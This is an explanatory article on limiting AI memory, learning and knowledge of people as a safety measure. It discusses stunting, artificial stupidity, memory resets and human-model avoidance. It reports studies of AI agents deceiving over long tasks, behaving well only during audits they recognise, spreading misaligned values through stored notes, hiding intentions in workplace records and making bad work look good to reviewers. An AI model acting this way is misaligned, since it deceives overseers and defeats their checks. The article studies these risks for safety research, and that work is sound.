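# Limits on memory and learning as a safety measure for AI systems that understand people

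## What can be limited when we limit an AI's memory or learning?

Some proposed safety measures for artificial intelligence limit what a system can carry over from one task to the next, its ability to keep learning after release, or its knowledge of people and dangerous subjects. Researchers who favour these limits expect a system with less to draw on to be easier to predict and control. Critics say the limits make a system less useful and can fail. They also say people may need the records that a limit would remove in order to check, correct or, where necessary, stop the system.

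Most of the debate is about large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and about agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running code or issuing a payment. "Memory" in these systems refers to several things, and limiting one can leave the others unchanged.

### Where a system keeps what it knows

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences the next. Weights start random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes learning as essentially this adjustment. A model's knowledge of French grammar or chemistry is spread across the weights, so there is no single entry that an engineer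 could find and delete.

The context window is the text a model can read at once while producing an answer, including the user's question, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any documents. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, compares it to a person's working memory, which is immediately available but limited in capacity. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens (word fragments), which Transformer puts at 25 novels. Long-running agents fill even large windows, though. Developers can summarise the older text to make room, but each summary loses detail. Du gives the example of an agent that has fifty exchanges a day and is told on the first day never to call the production database directly. After a week and three rounds of summary, that instruction may well be gone.

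External memory consists of notes or records stored outside the weights that software can put back into the context window. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts the memory of language models into these same three places. Where a memory is stored affects how easily an operator can control it. An operator can open a database, read an entry and delete it, but removing something from the weights may require editing or retraining the model, possibly with side effects. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates external stores as the strongest kind of memory for permissions and deletion logs, and memory inside the model as the weakest.

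### How a frozen model appears to remember a user

Most chat assistants run on a frozen model, which is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. Telling the assistant that it did a good job, for example, has no effect on its weights. The model also keeps no record of past conversations by itself, as RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* points out, so developers add a separate component to keep one. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one such component in detail. If a user mentions in one conversation that she is vegetarian and avoids dairy, a component like this can make that information available when she asks for dinner ideas a week later.

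1. **Extraction.** Software passes the newest pair of messages to a language model, together with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before them, and asks for facts worth keeping. The model returns a short note on the user's diet.
2. **Comparison and storage.** The software searches the existing notes for the ten closest in meaning. It does this by way of embeddings, lists of numbers that lie near each other when two texts mean similar things. The language model then chooses whether to add the new note, update an old one, delete one that the new note contradicts, or do nothing.
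3. **Retrieval.** A week later the new conversation opens with none of the old text in the context window. The software compares the new question with the stored notes and finds the one about diet.
4. **Return to the context.** The software places the note in the context window beside the question. The model reads it as it would read any other text, and suggests lentils where it might have suggested chicken.

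The weights don't change during these conversations, so if someone deletes the note and the old chat, the assistant retains nothing from the earlier conversations.

Someone also has to decide what to keep. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reproduces an instruction researchers used when evaluating Mem0. The instruction tells the model to record the person's name, emotional states, family planning, mental health activities and the dates of events, and to take memories only from the user's messages, not the assistant's replies. A store that follows this instruction will hold rather intimate details about the user and very little about what the assistant said or did.

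Memory in commercial AI systems has grown quickly. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained "saved memories" in April 2024, which relied on strong cues such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats and writes up what seems relevant without being asked. The 2026 version also updates its notes over time, so that the planned trip becomes a past one. Temporary chats create no memories, but deleting an ordinary chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. The page also says that OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns that setting off. Conversations can therefore slowly influence the weights of a later model, even though the weights of the model in use stay fixed.

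### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

Psychologists also sort memory by its content. Episodic memory is memory of particular events one took part in, semantic memory is memory of facts, and procedural memory is memory of how to do something, such as riding a bicycle. The psychologist Endel Tulving was the first to separate episodic from semantic memory. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) gives the example that recalling a trip to Paris draws on episodic memory, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France draws on semantic memory.

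Deployed models have a great deal of semantic and procedural memory because training stores facts and skills in their weights. The weights are frozen before the first user arrives, so a model retains a later episode only while it stays in the context window, unless software saves a record of it. In 2025, DeChant judged most such records to be poor approximations of human episodic memory. Products have improved since, but much of what they keep is condensed fact. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on three separate days, and the system condenses the three events into a single note that the user prefers day before month. That note is semantic memory, and the record of the separate corrections may be lost.

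Some psychologists and philosophers would deny that a machine can have episodic memory, because Tulving described it as conscious "mental time travel". DeChant instead uses a functional definition, a combined record of what happened, when and where. Researchers have applied the same test to scrub jays, which behave as if they recall what food they hid, where and when. The functional definition is enough for safety questions, which depend on what a system can do with a record. Han and colleagues likewise use the human terms to describe designs, and warn against reading them as evidence that a model's memory works like a person's.

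### Why developers train, freeze and then release

Continual learning means repeatedly or constantly updating a model's weights using data it receives after release. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, defines it similarly. Whether general AI needs continual learning is still disputed. The best-known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, so training only on new material changes the weights that its old abilities depended on. Psychologists and computer scientists have known of this effect in small networks since 1989, and large language models still show it.

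Some abilities that seem lost after training may still be there. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier findings that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can restore a lost ability. A lower test score therefore cannot show whether training erased the knowledge or only hid it, which matters when the goal is to remove that knowledge.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups researchers' methods for reducing the damage into three types. Replay mixes old data into the new training. Regularization limits how far the important weights can move. Dynamic architectures add capacity for new skills. For large changes, developers often resort to retraining on the old and new material together, which is slow and expensive.

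Yueyang Liu of Rice University and co-authors at Stanford dispute that forgetting is a defect. In simulations summarised in Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?*, they compared a learner that kept a million past examples with one that kept a thousand. The learner with the smaller memory did just as well on tasks that never came back, and under tighter computing limits, the systems with larger memories became worse at learning anything new. The tasks were variations on recognising handwritten digits, which is very different from dealing with people, but the result counts against the assumption that more memory always makes a better learner.

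Freezing a model's weights also has a safety rationale, because a developer's test results apply only to the weights that were tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that tests based only on a model's answers cannot distinguish a model that will stay well behaved after an update from one that will not. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) notes that further training on even benign material can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. According to Transformer, bad actors could easily teach a model to be racist if every user's feedback changed its weights. Another reason for freezing is consistency. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told the company's magazine that static weights are how present-day AI builds trust, because a system that worked yesterday should work today. Regulators of medical software have relied on a related idea, the "locked" algorithm.

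Developers usually train a model, test it, freeze it and release it, then bring out a successor some months later. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its Composer model more often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens from programmers' sessions with the model, converts the users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests before release. The cycle takes about five hours. Each version is still frozen while it serves users, but the freeze is shorter, which leaves less time for testing.

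### Four kinds of limit

Du writes the working of an agent as a pair of equations, which in simplified form are:

a = π(x, R(M, x); θ)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o)

The agent receives an input x, retrieves (R) whatever is relevant from its memory M, and produces an action a using a rule π that depends on the weights θ. It then updates (U) the memory based on its action and the feedback o, and uses the new memory M′ in producing its next action. Proposals for limiting memory and learning differ in which of these parts they restrict.

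Resetting or shortening memory changes M but leaves the weights as they were. A reset clears everything a system has gathered in a session, so the next session starts from the same state as the last one. Milder versions delete notes after a set number of days or keep only the latest turns of a conversation. RAND's guide recommends disabling or purging stored memory as a security control, partly to avoid exposing private data.

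Freezing a model's weights after release does not limit what it stores in memory. A frozen model with a large store of notes can behave quite differently in its hundredth week than in its first, because the notes shape its answers.

Developers can withhold knowledge from a model's weights, θ, before release. They can remove chosen material from the training data (data filtering) or try to remove knowledge from a trained model (unlearning). The knowledge may be about a dangerous subject, such as making biological weapons, or about how people judge, what they notice and how they react. Either way, the limit covers only the weights. DeChant observes that an agent with internet access may find the missing material and read it into its context window.

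A cap at human-level memory limits how much a system can retain or recall. It is the least well defined of the proposals, because models exceed people in some kinds of memory and fall short in others. Transformer suggests that a model may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people, yet a frozen model without notes has no record of yesterday. A human-level cap on facts would remove most of what makes these systems useful, while the same cap on memory of events would allow many of them to remember more than they do now.

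### What "understanding human behaviour" means

Here, a system understands human behaviour if it has a human model, meaning whatever in the system lets it predict how people think, judge or react. An assistant that reliably predicts that an angry customer will calm down after an apology has a human model, whether or not it is conscious or has feelings or sympathy.

Most of what a language model knows about people comes from training on text that people wrote, and is stored in its weights. It usually learns about a particular person later, and that information is kept in the context window or in notes. A reset removes what the system has gathered about one customer but leaves its general understanding of customers intact. Limiting that general understanding requires withholding knowledge, which is a much more drastic step.

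### The refund assistant

An online shop's AI assistant can illustrate these distinctions. It answers complaints and issues refunds, and customers rate each exchange. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar service agent to illustrate misevolution, which it defines as harmful change that results from an agent's own self-improvement, without an attacker. The paper names four parts of an agent that can change over time: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. The three versions of the refund assistant below start from the same trained model and shop policy, and differ only in the first two parts.

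The forgetting version of the assistant handles one customer at a time. Someone reports a broken kettle, the assistant checks the policy and pays the refund, and the software then clears the session. The assistant starts with the next customer in the same state as it started with the last. A customer who comes back the following day has to explain the problem again.

The note-keeping version records the complaint, the refund and the five-star rating. After several hundred cases, it may condense the records into a rule. In Du's returns example, the rule is that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. Software loads such rules into the context window when the next complaint arrives. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its notes. In the illustration by Shao and colleagues, the agent's memory links refunds with good ratings, and the agent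 begins to offer refunds to customers who have not asked for them. The weights have not changed, and a manager who reads the notes could find the faulty rule and delete it.

The retraining version uses the ratings to adjust the weights, much as Cursor does with programmers' reactions. If refunds earn high ratings, the model can develop the same tendency, which will then affect every customer who deals with the updated model. The manager has no note to delete, and would have to go back to an earlier version of the weights or retrain the model to remove the tendency.

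## Why would limits on memory or learning make an AI safer?

If the refund assistant forgets each customer, a mistake with one does not carry over to the next. The manager also knows what state the assistant will start in tomorrow, because it started in the same state today. Much of the current case for limits builds on these two advantages. The idea is older than language models, and the people who first proposed it were thinking about machines far more capable than any person.

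### Stunting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how people could keep control of an AI that surpasses them in nearly every field. Developers could try to give it goals that suit people, or they could limit what it can do. He called one way of limiting it "stunting". According to John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, stunting could mean running the AI on slow hardware, reducing its memory or restricting the data it can process. A developer who is unsure of the system's goals can still use these limits to reduce its ability to do harm.

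Bostrom doubted that developers would find the right amount of stunting, since too much leaves the AI as dumb software and too little may let it overcome its handicaps. He had similar doubts about restricting data. Even if a developer let an AI see only facts about peptide chemistry, a superintelligent system could infer a good deal from them about other subjects, or work things out by reasoning alone.

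*Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, adds that stunting an AI may only delay the problem, because a careful developer's limited AI could fall behind an unlimited one built by someone less careful. The post also says this may be too pessimistic, since a limited AI could still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable position.

One participant thought developers could find the right limits more easily if they set them separately for each skill, and suggested marking whole events for the AI to forget. Another replied that an AI with no access to its own code might still build a stronger intelligence in its data, much as a model with frozen weights can change its behaviour through the notes it keeps.

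Bostrom's dilemma is less severe for current systems than for the one he imagined. A developer can delete everything an assistant has recorded about its customers without affecting its French or its arithmetic. The developer can therefore set a separate limit for each kind of information, and some of these limits may be easy to get right.

### Artificial stupidity

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer by keeping it at or below the level of an average person. An AGI is a system that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. They adapted the idea of "artificial stupidity", which already referred to deliberate mistakes that make software seem more human or more enjoyable. For example, programmers gave chatbots typing errors, and made enemies in video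 games miss their first shot so that the player would notice the attack.

| Resource | Their estimate for people | Their proposal for an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10¹⁵ bits | Use far less, perhaps 10⁷ bits; more than 10 Gb is unsafe |
| Working memory | About seven items | Allow two or three pointers to stored items |
| Memory access | No clear estimate | Make retrieval slower than a person's |
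| Processing time | Up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | Add delays that grow with the complexity of the task |
| Clock speed | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz | Measure the brain better first, or build hardware more like it |
| Computing power | At most 10¹⁷ operations per second | Limit the operations and also the algorithms |

The delays would follow Hick's law, a finding in psychology that the time people take to make a choice rises linearly with its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. When the options are equally likely, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, so a choice among eight (3 bits) would add three times as much delay as a choice between two (1 bit).

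Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed limiting storage because they worried that an AGI with 10 Gb could keep an offline copy of Wikipedia and so have permanent access to a huge body of human knowledge. Their preferred limit of 10⁷ bits comes from Alan Turing, who in 1950 thought it a feasible size for a machine that could pass as human in conversation. Today, a small language model with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 billion bits, or 1,600 times as much. Applied literally, the limit would rule out the systems that people now want to make safer, which is the "too much" side of Bostrom's dilemma.

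Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also bar the system from rewriting its own code and build in some human biases. They expected an AGI with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, to fail at planning a takeover. This is hard to believe, because people prone to the same fallacy have carried out many coups and frauds. They also advise caution with biases, since some lead to irrational behaviour.

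The paper acknowledges that preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and may even conflict with keeping the system open to correction. It also acknowledges that a system under such heavy constraints may not be able to show general intelligence. The design assumes that the first AGI will be a neural-network imitation of the brain, and it offers no route to a safe superintelligence. Both the paper and a shorter version, *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), acknowledge that an AI with limited hardware could think at human speed and still be much smarter than people. *Artificial Stupidity* also says that an AI must understand human limitations to be safe, which is hard to reconcile with proposals to withhold knowledge of people.

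*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) treats artificial stupidity as a distinct approach to AI safety that aims to align memory, processing and speed with human capabilities. In an online discussion of the 2018 paper, one reader objected that the limits would work only if every laboratory adopted them, while each had a selfish reason to make its own AI a little smarter than the others. One of the paper's authors replied that he saw the limits as a way to contain a system during safety testing, and that developers might use several such sub-human AGIs to help design safer ones. This more modest claim is easier to defend, because a laboratory can limit a system during testing without waiting for its competitors, although the limits offer no protection once it removes them.

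### DeChant's four risks

DeChant takes a narrower approach, considering only episodic memory and what new things it would let an agent do. He describes how this memory could help people monitor agents, and he does not oppose giving agents the ability. But he identifies four risks that researchers should study before it becomes common.

**Sustained deception.** An agent can tell a simple lie without remembering anything, for example by always denying that it did something wrong. A deception that runs through several stages is harder, because the agent has to remember what it has done and what it has told people about it.

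DeChant supports this with an experiment on GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now several generations old. Researchers pressured the model to perform an illegal act in a simulation. It engaged in strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning as when it had none. This is only indirect evidence about memory. DeChant himself calls the scratchpad a crude form of memory, and it also gives a model room to reason, so the additional deception may have come from the reasoning rather than from having a record.

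A newer experiment, *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the situation he describes. It gave 11 leading models a series of 14 connected consulting tasks for a start-up, from estimating the market to planning the launch. A second model acted as supervisor, giving feedback and updating its trust in the first. Unexpected events added pressure. In a mild one, part of a survey was missing, and in a severe one, all the primary research was lost, which gave the model a reason to invent results. After the last task, a separate auditing model read the whole history and looked for deception.

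Deception varied between models and increased with pressure. Some models that had seemed honest in short tests deceived substantially in the long one. Xu and colleagues also found "chains of deception", in which one misrepresentation led to others that escalated. A test of single answers would miss these chains. These results support DeChant's view that deception can develop over a long piece of work. However, Xu and colleagues mainly compared models and levels of pressure, so their results do not show whether clearing the agent's memory between tasks would have made it more honest.

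An agent may remember things its user would rather it forgot, and pass them on. DeChant gives the examples of one member of a household using a robot's memories to spy on the others, a company collecting commercially valuable information through agents it rents out, and a government searching agents' memories for signs of forbidden political activity. All of this could happen even if the agent had no bad goals. The risk of such misuse is the most straightforward reason to delete memories, because nobody can misuse a record that no longer exists.

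Memory makes an AI agent harder to predict, because nobody can know before release which events it will experience or how it will apply them later. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner go to the neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. When the owner later asks it to bake biscuits, the robot goes into the flat itself, not having noticed that the neighbour had given the owner permission. DeChant compares recalled events to the examples that users put in a prompt. Researchers have shown that several hundred well-chosen examples can override a language model's safety training, and he suggests that a set of memories could do the same, either by accident or because an attacker arranged it.

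**Situational awareness** is a model's ability to connect its general knowledge with its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested or is in real use. DeChant argues that without episodic memory, a model can have only a very limited form of it. An agent that remembers earlier safety audits could learn when they happen and what they contain, then behave well only during them. Forgetting would make it harder to learn these patterns, but a model can still recognize an unrealistic test within a single session.

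DeChant also gives a practical reason to start with this kind of memory. An agent can look up missing facts online, but it usually cannot look up its own past, so its history may be the easiest information to withhold.

### The argument from testing

Freezing and resetting a system keeps it close to the one that its developer tested. In Du's equations, freezing fixes the weights θ, and a reset returns the memory M to its starting value, M₀. The first action of every session is then:

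a = π(x, R(M₀, x); θ)

Only the customer's request differs from one session to the next. If the shop has not changed the assistant's instructions or tools since testing, the ten-thousandth customer gets the same assistant that passed the tests.

Freezing an AI assistant's weights does not make it worse at handling refunds, because a system can be good at a task without continuing to learn while it performs it. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, calls this distinction between learning and competence crucial to understanding how people might control AI.

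Notes make the assistant harder to test. Suppose it can keep twenty notes, each a yes or no, such as whether the courier is reliable or whether customers like a long apology. The notes can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. Testing each combination a thousand times would take more than a billion conversations, and each additional note would double the total. Real notes are whole sentences, and a store may hold thousands of them, so no developer could test every possible combination.

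This calculation overstates the problem, because most of those states may well behave alike. A note about date formats is unlikely to change who gets a refund. Developers can also learn a lot by testing a sample. If they choose 3,000 memory states at random and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one state in a thousand fails the test, however many states there are. Among the million or so states in the example, that could still leave about a thousand that fail.

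However, the sample must resemble the memories that will build up in use. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to doubt that it would. A real memory store develops over a long history, in which earlier notes influence which later notes the system writes and keeps. A developer can fill an artificial store with just as many notes, but may be unable to reproduce that history.

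In Redwood's example, an AI occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. The objection usually has little effect, but sometimes the AI leaves a note encouraging later copies of itself to act on the objection. Copies that read the note are more likely to write similar ones. An attitude that tests before release seldom or never found could become common this way. Values that involve long-term influence are especially likely to spread, since they give the AI a reason to pass them on. Seth Herd makes a broader form of the argument in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). He expects models with lasting memory to accumulate new beliefs and behaviours that may change the goals they effectively pursue.

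Redwood's post describes the risk as speculative, with no clear, concrete examples when it was written. It suggests precautions such as deleting long-term memory periodically, keeping several separate memory stores, and running some copies with no memory at all. A developer could also use a copy without access to the shared memories to monitor the others. A spreading idea would have a harder time reaching that copy, but the copy might miss a bad action because it lacked the context.

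Testing can't cover every request, even for a frozen assistant that resets, because customers can phrase a complaint in far more than a million ways. A reset cannot prevent the first error, but it can stop that error from influencing later sessions through memory. If an assistant that resets wrongly pays one customer in a thousand, a shop with 10,000 customers can expect about ten wrong payments. If the assistant keeps notes, the first wrong payment may become a precedent, and the error rate can rise with every customer who follows. Resetting offers less protection within a long session, because the context window fills up and the assistant moves further from its starting state.

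### The argument from planning

The argument from planning extends DeChant's point about deception to any scheme that takes longer than one session. Someone carrying out such a scheme needs to know which steps are complete, what comes next and what they have told other people. An agent that loses all this at every reset has to start again. If the refund assistant hid a wrong payment on Monday, it would not know on Tuesday that it had anything to hide. If asked about the payment, it might well contradict what it said on Monday, which would make the deception easier to catch.

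The argument does not cover harm an agent can do in one session, or a bad tendency already in the weights. For example, a model that always denies its mistakes will deny them after every reset. The argument also assumes that the record exists only in the agent's memory, but the agent's surroundings may preserve much of it.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, study this possibility mathematically. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came before it. A reader who finds the corner of a page folded knows that the page was once unfolded and that she stopped there, so she does not have to memorise the page number. Their main theorem concerns a history H that contains more than one observation and at least one artifact. It proves that there is a shorter history H′, with one observation fewer,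 for which:

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reveals about another, and Oₜ₊₁ is the agent's next observation. The agent can drop one entry from its record and still predict that observation equally well, because the artifact already implies the missing entry.

They then tested whether simple learning agents benefit from such traces. The agents had to find a hidden goal on a 13-by-13 grid and could see only the area around them. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward when the shortest path was visible than an agent with 64 weights per action and no visible path. Only some of the other paths helped. Martin and colleagues also report that agents can benefit from a trail they leave themselves, without anyone designing them to use it.

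These agents are much simpler than language models. "Memory" in the experiments means the number of weights available for learning, not a record of past events, and the agents kept what they had learned when they returned to the start. The study therefore does not show that a language model could resume a secret plan after a reset, but it does show that limiting what is inside an agent may restrict its behaviour less than expected if the environment holds useful traces.

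An office contains many such traces. Redwood's post lists shared code and workplace chats among the things that can act as long-term memory. The refund assistant could open the payments database on Tuesday, see that it had paid the same customer twice on Monday, and work out roughly what happened.

The agent could not learn from the database why it made the second payment, or that it meant to hide it. To carry that intention past the reset, it would have to leave a message somewhere it will look again, such as the notes field of an order, where the manager may look too. The planning argument therefore holds in a weaker form. A reset can force an agent to keep its plan in places that people can inspect, but this helps only if somebody inspects them and the agent cannot disguise the message as ordinary text.

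To remove the traces as well, an operator would have to reset the workspace along with the agent, which is easy in a test environment but unworkable for a shop that needs its payment records. The operator also can't erase what customers remember. A reader of Redwood's post asked whether people might serve as a memory bank between prompts, and in a small way they already do. A customer who writes that the assistant promised her a second refund yesterday is giving it a memory, and after a reset it has no record of its own to check her claim against.

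## Should an AI be kept from understanding the people who oversee it?

Even after a reset, the refund assistant keeps what its model learned in training about how people think, including how they judge an AI's work. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar (then at DeepMind) and Scott Garrabrant (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) discuss whether advanced AI would be safer without this knowledge. They wanted safety researchers to put more effort into systems that don't model people, alongside the existing work on systems that do.

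The argument starts from the difference between what a person wants and what she approves of. Her actual preferences are what she would want after careful reflection, while her approval depends on what looks good to her with limited time and information. Developers can record approval much more easily, so they usually train AI systems on it. For example, many developers train one model to predict which answers people will rate highly, then train a chat assistant to give answers that this model scores highly.

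### The transit design

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AGI to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its engineers first run it on invented cities, some of them outlandish, and study the results. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and measurements in their favour. The engineers then have to decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

If the system knows a lot about transit but nothing about how people judge designs, it can make a bad design look good only by luck, so a design that impresses the engineers reviewing it is probably good. A system that also knows what engineers approve of can impress them by making a bad design look good. For example, it might give most of its report to features that reviewers like and mention an overcrowded interchange only in an appendix. This can happen even if nobody intended the system to deceive, because training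 that rewards approval will favour good-looking bad designs wherever they are easier to produce than good ones.

Kumar and Garrabrant say the engineers lose an independent audit, which they compare to an exam. A student's score shows fairly well what she knows if she has studied the subject, but if she has only practised on past papers, a high score may just show that she is good at passing exams.

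To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose the system produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and 90% of the good designs look good to the engineers. If the system knows only about transit, 5% of the bad designs also look good to them. If it also knows how to please the engineers, 50% do.

| | Knows only transit | Also knows how to please the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that look good | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
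| Bad designs that look good | 45 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Chance that a good-looking design is good | 90 / 135 = 67% | 90 / 540 = 17% |

The engineers are equally good at recognising a good design in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence in the second. There, it raises the chance that a design is good only from 10% to 17%, so the check is hardly worth doing.

The example assumes that knowledge of people doesn't improve the designs, which is unlikely for a system that people will ride on. If bad designs still looked good 50% of the time, the share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to about 53% before a good-looking design was again 67% likely to be good. Whether human models are worth having therefore depends partly on how much they improve the work.

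The engineers could also add a test that doesn't depend on their opinion, such as a simulation of travel times. Suppose 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones pass it, whether or not they look good. Of the 540 good-looking designs in the second column, about 81 good ones and 22 or 23 bad ones would pass, so about 78% of the designs that passed both checks would be good. This kind of test works for transit because engineers can measure reliability and travel time, but nobody has a similar measure of whether a plan serves human values in general.

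Removing human models does not make the audit completely independent. If the engineers reject each flawed design and adjust the system until they stop finding flaws, they may select a version whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people correct the system, while a system with a human model can aim at approval throughout its work.

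### Manipulation and bugs

The same concern applies to anything an AI might do that people would disapprove of, such as hiding its activity or breaking into a secure system. A good psychological model would help it predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that modelling people is "very close" to manipulating them, meaning that a small change to a system that does one could produce a system that does the other.

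One reader of the post thought this sounded like magical thinking. He imagined a data scientist in a police department who builds a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Hardly anyone would tell her to stop because her model is too similar to one that plans the perfect crime. His argument works for a narrow predictor, which has no goals and takes no actions, but it is less convincing for an agent that already plans and acts, because the agent could use the same predictions to choose what to tell its overseers.

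Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. If developers make a mistake in a system's objective, the two would rather it pursue something abstract, like solving puzzles, than something closely tied to what people care about. OpenAI researchers made a similar error in 2019 while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored text that people would rate lowest. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. Reversing the reward would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed another part of the training objective, so the text remained fluent. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished.

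The bug was harmful because the training process had learned what people dislike. In a system that solves puzzles, a reversed objective would probably just produce bad solutions. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly argue that if an AI cares about human values but has weak security, other parties can influence it by threatening what people value.

Two further concerns are more speculative. A very detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them may develop internal parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

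### What a system without human models would lack

Kumar and Garrabrant list four difficulties with their own proposal, and present their arguments as reasons for more research rather than as decisive.

They find it hard to see how people would put such a system to good use. It might prove theorems or build objects atom by atom, but someone would still have to use these abilities to make the future better. Giving a few people, or even everyone, a very powerful tool does not ensure that they will use it well.

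Tasks that seem unrelated to people also contain information about them. A transit system serves human passengers, so even a description of the task includes information about them. A set of abstract puzzles reveals something about its designer. One commenter on the post warned that pushing hard against human modelling might leave a system with human models that are fewer but implicit and harder to inspect.

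Developers would also have to specify each task without relying on the system to understand what they mean. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things people care about. If engineers planning a transit network ask only for the shortest average journey, the system may close every station in a poor suburb, because nobody told it that serving the suburb matters. An AI that models people could guess that the engineers would object.

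The last difficulty is that some human ways of thinking may be both useful enough that developers want to reproduce them and impossible to separate from information about what people prefer. Refusing to reproduce them would then carry the same competitive risk as stunting.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, made a more general version of this objection in a comment on the post. He treats choosing an AI's behaviour as a search through a huge space of possibilities. Each bit of information about what people want halves that space, so ten bits narrow it to about a thousandth of its size. The most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits, and a system with that much information about what people want already understands them very well.

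### Garrabrant and Shah's disagreement

Garrabrant and Shah, who worked at DeepMind, discussed the question at length in 2021. Both thought that an AI that models people is harder to oversee than one that doesn't. They disagreed about how much developers could do about it and what they would have to give up to do it.

Shah argued that how much an AI models people depends mainly on what they ask it to do, and much less on who provides the feedback in training. An AI that works on physics will need to know little about people even if people train it, while one that works in sales or marketing will learn a lot about them however it is trained. He therefore supported moving AI development towards work such as physics and engineering, and continuing to use human feedback.

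Garrabrant replied that human feedback on an AI's reasoning also carries information about people. A developer can judge a physics system by its results alone, such as whether its predictions match an experiment. But if people also assess its reasoning, the system can learn what they find convincing. Shah accepted this. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, but add only about 1% in a marketing system, which would contain a lot of it anyway. He said he had made up the tenfold figure.

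Shah still considered this feedback worth having, because a system that people judge only by its results may reach them in ways nobody would accept. Such a system would also have to develop the ability to reason through something like evolution, instead of learning from people who already know how. Garrabrant agreed that this was a serious risk, but said it was a different kind of risk from manipulation, so he wanted researchers to study both.

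Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019. He now worried less that a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, and more that overseers would be unable to tell which it was doing. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of serious work, engineers might have tools that show roughly what an AI is thinking about, well enough to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing honest reasoning about people from attempts to manipulate them. With such tools, engineers could enforce a rule against all reasoning about people, but not one against only manipulative reasoning.

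Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He expected that methods such as examining a model's internal concepts for signs of deception and testing it on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour would together work well enough. He also doubted that a system with little human modelling could be useful enough to matter, and judged the usual approach of human feedback and oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work. If a scientific system did become far more intelligent than people, he would be more afraid of it than of a system trained under human oversight. It might seek more resources, start learning about the world, and quickly find out about the people in it.

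Garrabrant thought his approach had been neglected and wasn't satisfied with any of the alternatives, but he did not claim that it would probably succeed. As an example, he suggested that a scientific AI could help develop brain-scanning technology, which people might then use to run simulated researchers instead of an alien form of AI. He called the plan silly and offered it only to show that scientific ability alone might be enough.

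Some later research supports Shah's view that models of humans can help oversight. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling people's beliefs about what an AI did to interpret their feedback correctly, since people who misunderstand its behaviour may give misleading feedback. For instance, a manager might approve a refund because she wrongly believes that the assistant checked the receipt. A learning system that doesn't model her belief may conclude that receipts don't matter to her, while one that does can work out that she values the check.

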